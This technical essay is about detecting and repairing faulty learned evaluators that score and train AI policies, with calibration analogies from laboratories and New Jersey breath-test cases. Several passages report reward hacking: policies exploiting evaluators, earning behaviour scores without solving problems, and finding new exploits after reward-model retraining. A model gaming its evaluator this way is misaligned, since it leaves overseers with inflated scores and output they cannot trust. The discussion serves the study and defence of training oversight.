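Huang and colleagues tested how well a vision-language model, a less reliable judge, could replace the simulator. The model recognised 82% of the robot's successes and wrongly accepted 24% of its failures. Suppose an old and a new policy each succeed 60% of the time. The model would pass about 59% of each policy's attempts. If the new policy's failures were more convincing and the model accepted 40% of them, the new policy's pass rate would rise to 65% with no real improvement. A panel of editors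 misled in the same way would also report a false gain.

The number of cases is harder to carry over to the summary service. The sealed judge of the robot arms could run up to 1,000 pairs per update, and the driving judge had 16,685 frames. If readers prefer the new policy's summary 55% of the time, a fixed-size test at the usual 5% level needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of confirming the gain. With 100 comparisons a week, the service could reliably confirm a new version only if readers preferred it about 64% of the time or more. It also has to buy new verdicts for every new policy, while a simulator can reuse the same pool of cases to score any policy.

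In one part of the study, a human safety driver rode in a full-size van and decided when to take over, without knowing which of two software versions was driving. The score was the share of the route completed before the driver first took over. On the main route, the newer version got further in all six pairs of drives, by 10.4 metres on average, but neither version ever finished. The sequential test was inconclusive, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.57. The six comparisons suggest that the newer version was better, but they are far too few to measure by how much.

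Verdicts used to decide whether to accept an update can't also serve as audit labels. The sequential test stops when the differences so far look large, so their average overstates the gain. The service needs a separate sample to report how good the accepted policy is.

### What a laboratory does after a failed calibration

Even a careful acceptance test lets some faults through, and laboratories have rules for handling those they discover later. NATA's *Meeting test method requirements for equipment out of calibration* (2021), from Australia's laboratory accreditation body, tells a laboratory to stop issuing reports that depend on the faulty equipment and to recalibrate or replace it. The laboratory then works out how much the fault could have changed its results. It reissues the affected reports with an explanation if the effect is minimal, and withdraws them if the effect is significant.

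US rules for clinical laboratories, in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, require a laboratory to evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run when a control or calibration check fails. If a reported result is wrong, the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the laboratory to promptly notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report, and keep both the original and corrected reports.

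A laboratory with no intermediate checks can't narrow this period. According to guidance from the accreditation body PJLA (2021), the instrument could have gone wrong as early as the day it came back from its last calibration or as late as the day before the next one. The guidance also treats the condition in which the laboratory finds the instrument as the condition in which the laboratory used it. For an evaluator, this means checking the stored version that produced the scores, because a check done only after retraining gives no information about the old scores.

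NATA also covers equipment that a laboratory used outside its calibrated range, such as a force sensor calibrated from 5 to 50 kilonewtons but used at 0.5 kilonewtons. If a later calibration shows that the sensor works at that force, the laboratory can keep the old results, with a note if the sensor had never been calibrated in that range. An evaluator checked on 80-word summaries and used on 200-word ones has the same problem. But if a later version scores long summaries well, that is only weak evidence that the earlier version did, because retraining may have changed that ability.

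Tracing can be difficult, as a case about breath tests for drunk driving shows. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered machines that technicians calibrate with a solution heated to 34°C. Prosecutors had charged an officer with failing to check the solution's temperature with a NIST-traceable thermometer. According to Courthouse News, an expert testified that a one-degree error could change a blood-alcohol reading by 7%. A reading of 0.080 could then mean a true level of about 0.075.

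The thermometer was the only temperature check that didn't rely on a device made and calibrated by the breath tester's own manufacturer. The state argued that other safeguards made it unnecessary, but the court ruled the results inadmissible because the state hadn't shown that they were reliable without the thermometer. The court also ordered the state to notify the 20,667 people whose breath samples the officer's calibrations had affected.

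That list proved incomplete. In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the same court dealt with a man whose earlier conviction came from a county the state had considered unaffected. Prosecutors had argued that he must be unaffected because nobody had notified him. The court solved this by matching the serial number of the machine used in each test with the calibration records, using a spreadsheet of 236,664 tests. More than six years after the first ruling, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *State of New Jersey v. Thomas Zingis* (2025) announced public access to two documents for finding affected tests.

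The news service can avoid such a search by recording the evaluator version, policy version and date with every score. It should do the same for every label the evaluator produces, since those labels may be used to train later versions.

### Three policies trained by a faulty evaluator

In this example with invented numbers, the service's evaluator passes a check and fails the next one three weeks later. Between the two checks, the service uses it to train policies A, B and C. After the failure, the service stops using the evaluator and has readers judge 256 stored summaries from each of these policies and 256 from the policy before A.

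| Policy | Reported score | Readers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three updates | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The difference between any two of the readers' averages has a margin of error of at most about 0.09, so C is clearly worse than A and probably worse than the original policy, while A's small gain could be chance. The 1,024 verdicts use ten weeks of the service's label budget. Rescoring a human-labelled anchor set with each stored version of the evaluator would need no new labels, and might show that the fault began with the second update.

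The service can now correct its records by replacing C's 0.78 with 0.56. For a shop scale, that would be the end of the matter. But C learned from the wrong scores, and it will write the same summaries tomorrow. In a simplified description, each round moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises its score, which is the sum of true quality Q and the evaluator's bias B:

$$\theta_3 = \theta_0 + \eta\sum_{t=1}^{3}\nabla\bigl[Q(\theta_{t-1}) + B_t(\theta_{t-1})\bigr]$$

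where η is the step size. Setting B to zero from the fourth round onwards doesn't remove the three bias terms already in θ₃. If the evaluator had overrated everything by the same amount, B would be constant and its slope zero, so the policies would need no repair.

More training with a corrected evaluator could undo the damage, but only if the policy still sometimes writes something better for the evaluator to reward. Suppose C now writes a short summary once in 10,000 attempts. A round of 5,000 attempts has a 61% chance of containing none, and the evaluator's higher scores for short summaries would then have no effect.

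Wolf and colleagues warn of this loss of variety when each round continues from the latest policy. They also tried a partial rollback, which starts the next round from a blend of the latest policy and the version that policy was trained from. They measured the KL penalty from that blend, so this safeguard would tend to preserve any damage the blend still contained. In their simulated-human experiments, both partial rollback and continuing from the latest policy often failed to undo early overoptimisation.

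The service should therefore withdraw C, compare A directly with the original policy, and return to whichever does better. It should also delete the labels that the evaluator produced while it was faulty, or the next version will learn the same bias. The readers' verdicts on C's summaries are still valid, and the service can use them to train the evaluator once the investigation is over.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

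| Fault | What to do with past scores | What to do with the policies |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shifted by the same amount | Rescale them and review pass decisions | Keep them |
| The order of outputs changed | Rescore with a version that has passed a check | Compare each with the last accepted policy |
| Scores bunched together | Withdraw them, then rescore with a sound version | Compare each with the last accepted policy |
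| Nobody checked the evaluator on such outputs | Check the stored version, then amend or withdraw | Pause updates until the result is in |
| The policy exploits the evaluator | Withdraw them | Roll back, then retrain with a corrected evaluator |
| Readers' standard changed | Keep them with their date and rescore under the new standard | Retrain towards the new standard |

Some faults lie in how the evaluator combines its criteria. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward was the sum of separate scores for correct answers and for desirable behaviour. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy could earn the behaviour scores without solving the problem. Changing the weights would only have moved the fault elsewhere, so the proposed fix rewards behaviour only when the answer is correct. The news service could similarly give readability points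 only to summaries with no factual errors.

Retraining the evaluator on known faults doesn't make it safe to use without a new check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on examples of the behaviours a policy had exploited. The retrained model was about as accurate on a test set as the original. When a policy was trained against it, scores on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploited behaviours were new. An accuracy test before retraining the policy would not have predicted this, so the service also has to check the evaluator while the policy trains.

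A repaired evaluator can still be good enough to train a replacement policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used repaired reward functions to train new policies from scratch in three simulated environments, including traffic control and blood-sugar management. The new policies were near-optimal in all three. But in the blood-sugar task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so the paper recommends training the new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used. If the service followed this advice, it would treat its evaluator as checked only for the training lengths it had tested.

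### The cost of rolling back good updates

A strict acceptance test also rejects improvements. Huang and colleagues measured this in a driving loop they designed to improve the policy by having it imitate expert drivers on new frames each round. The starting policy scored 0.638 in Boston.

| What decided each update | Final score in Boston |
|---|---|
| The learned critic | 0.649 |
| The sealed test | 0.674 |
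| True scores on the loop's own frames | 0.689 |

The sealed test accepted all 11 large gains, while the critic accepted only one of them. The test left the other 21 updates undecided, and the loop rolled them back. Most of these were small improvements, so the test ended 0.015 below the decisions based on true scores. Those decisions did better here because gains on the loop's own frames carried over to Boston. In the runs that started from the released policy, relying on the same kind of evidence would have kept 8 policies that were worse in Boston.

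With the robot arms, the sealed test had no clear advantage in the final result. The policies it chose ended 0.18 above their starting success rate, compared with 0.21 for those the classifier chose. On new starting positions, the sealed test's policies gained more, 0.06 compared with 0.02.

For the news service, rolling back an undecided update is usually safer than keeping it. The service can store the rejected policy and test it again, whereas a bad policy that it keeps will shape the next round's training data. But a service that rolls back every small gain may never improve. If each weekly update raised readers' preference by only one percentage point, confirming one update would take about 19,600 comparisons. Four such updates together would raise it to 54%, and confirming that gain would take only about 1,200.

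The service could therefore keep training a candidate in the background and compare it with the published policy every few months. The candidate might learn to exploit the evaluator in the meantime, but readers would see its summaries only in the test until it passed.
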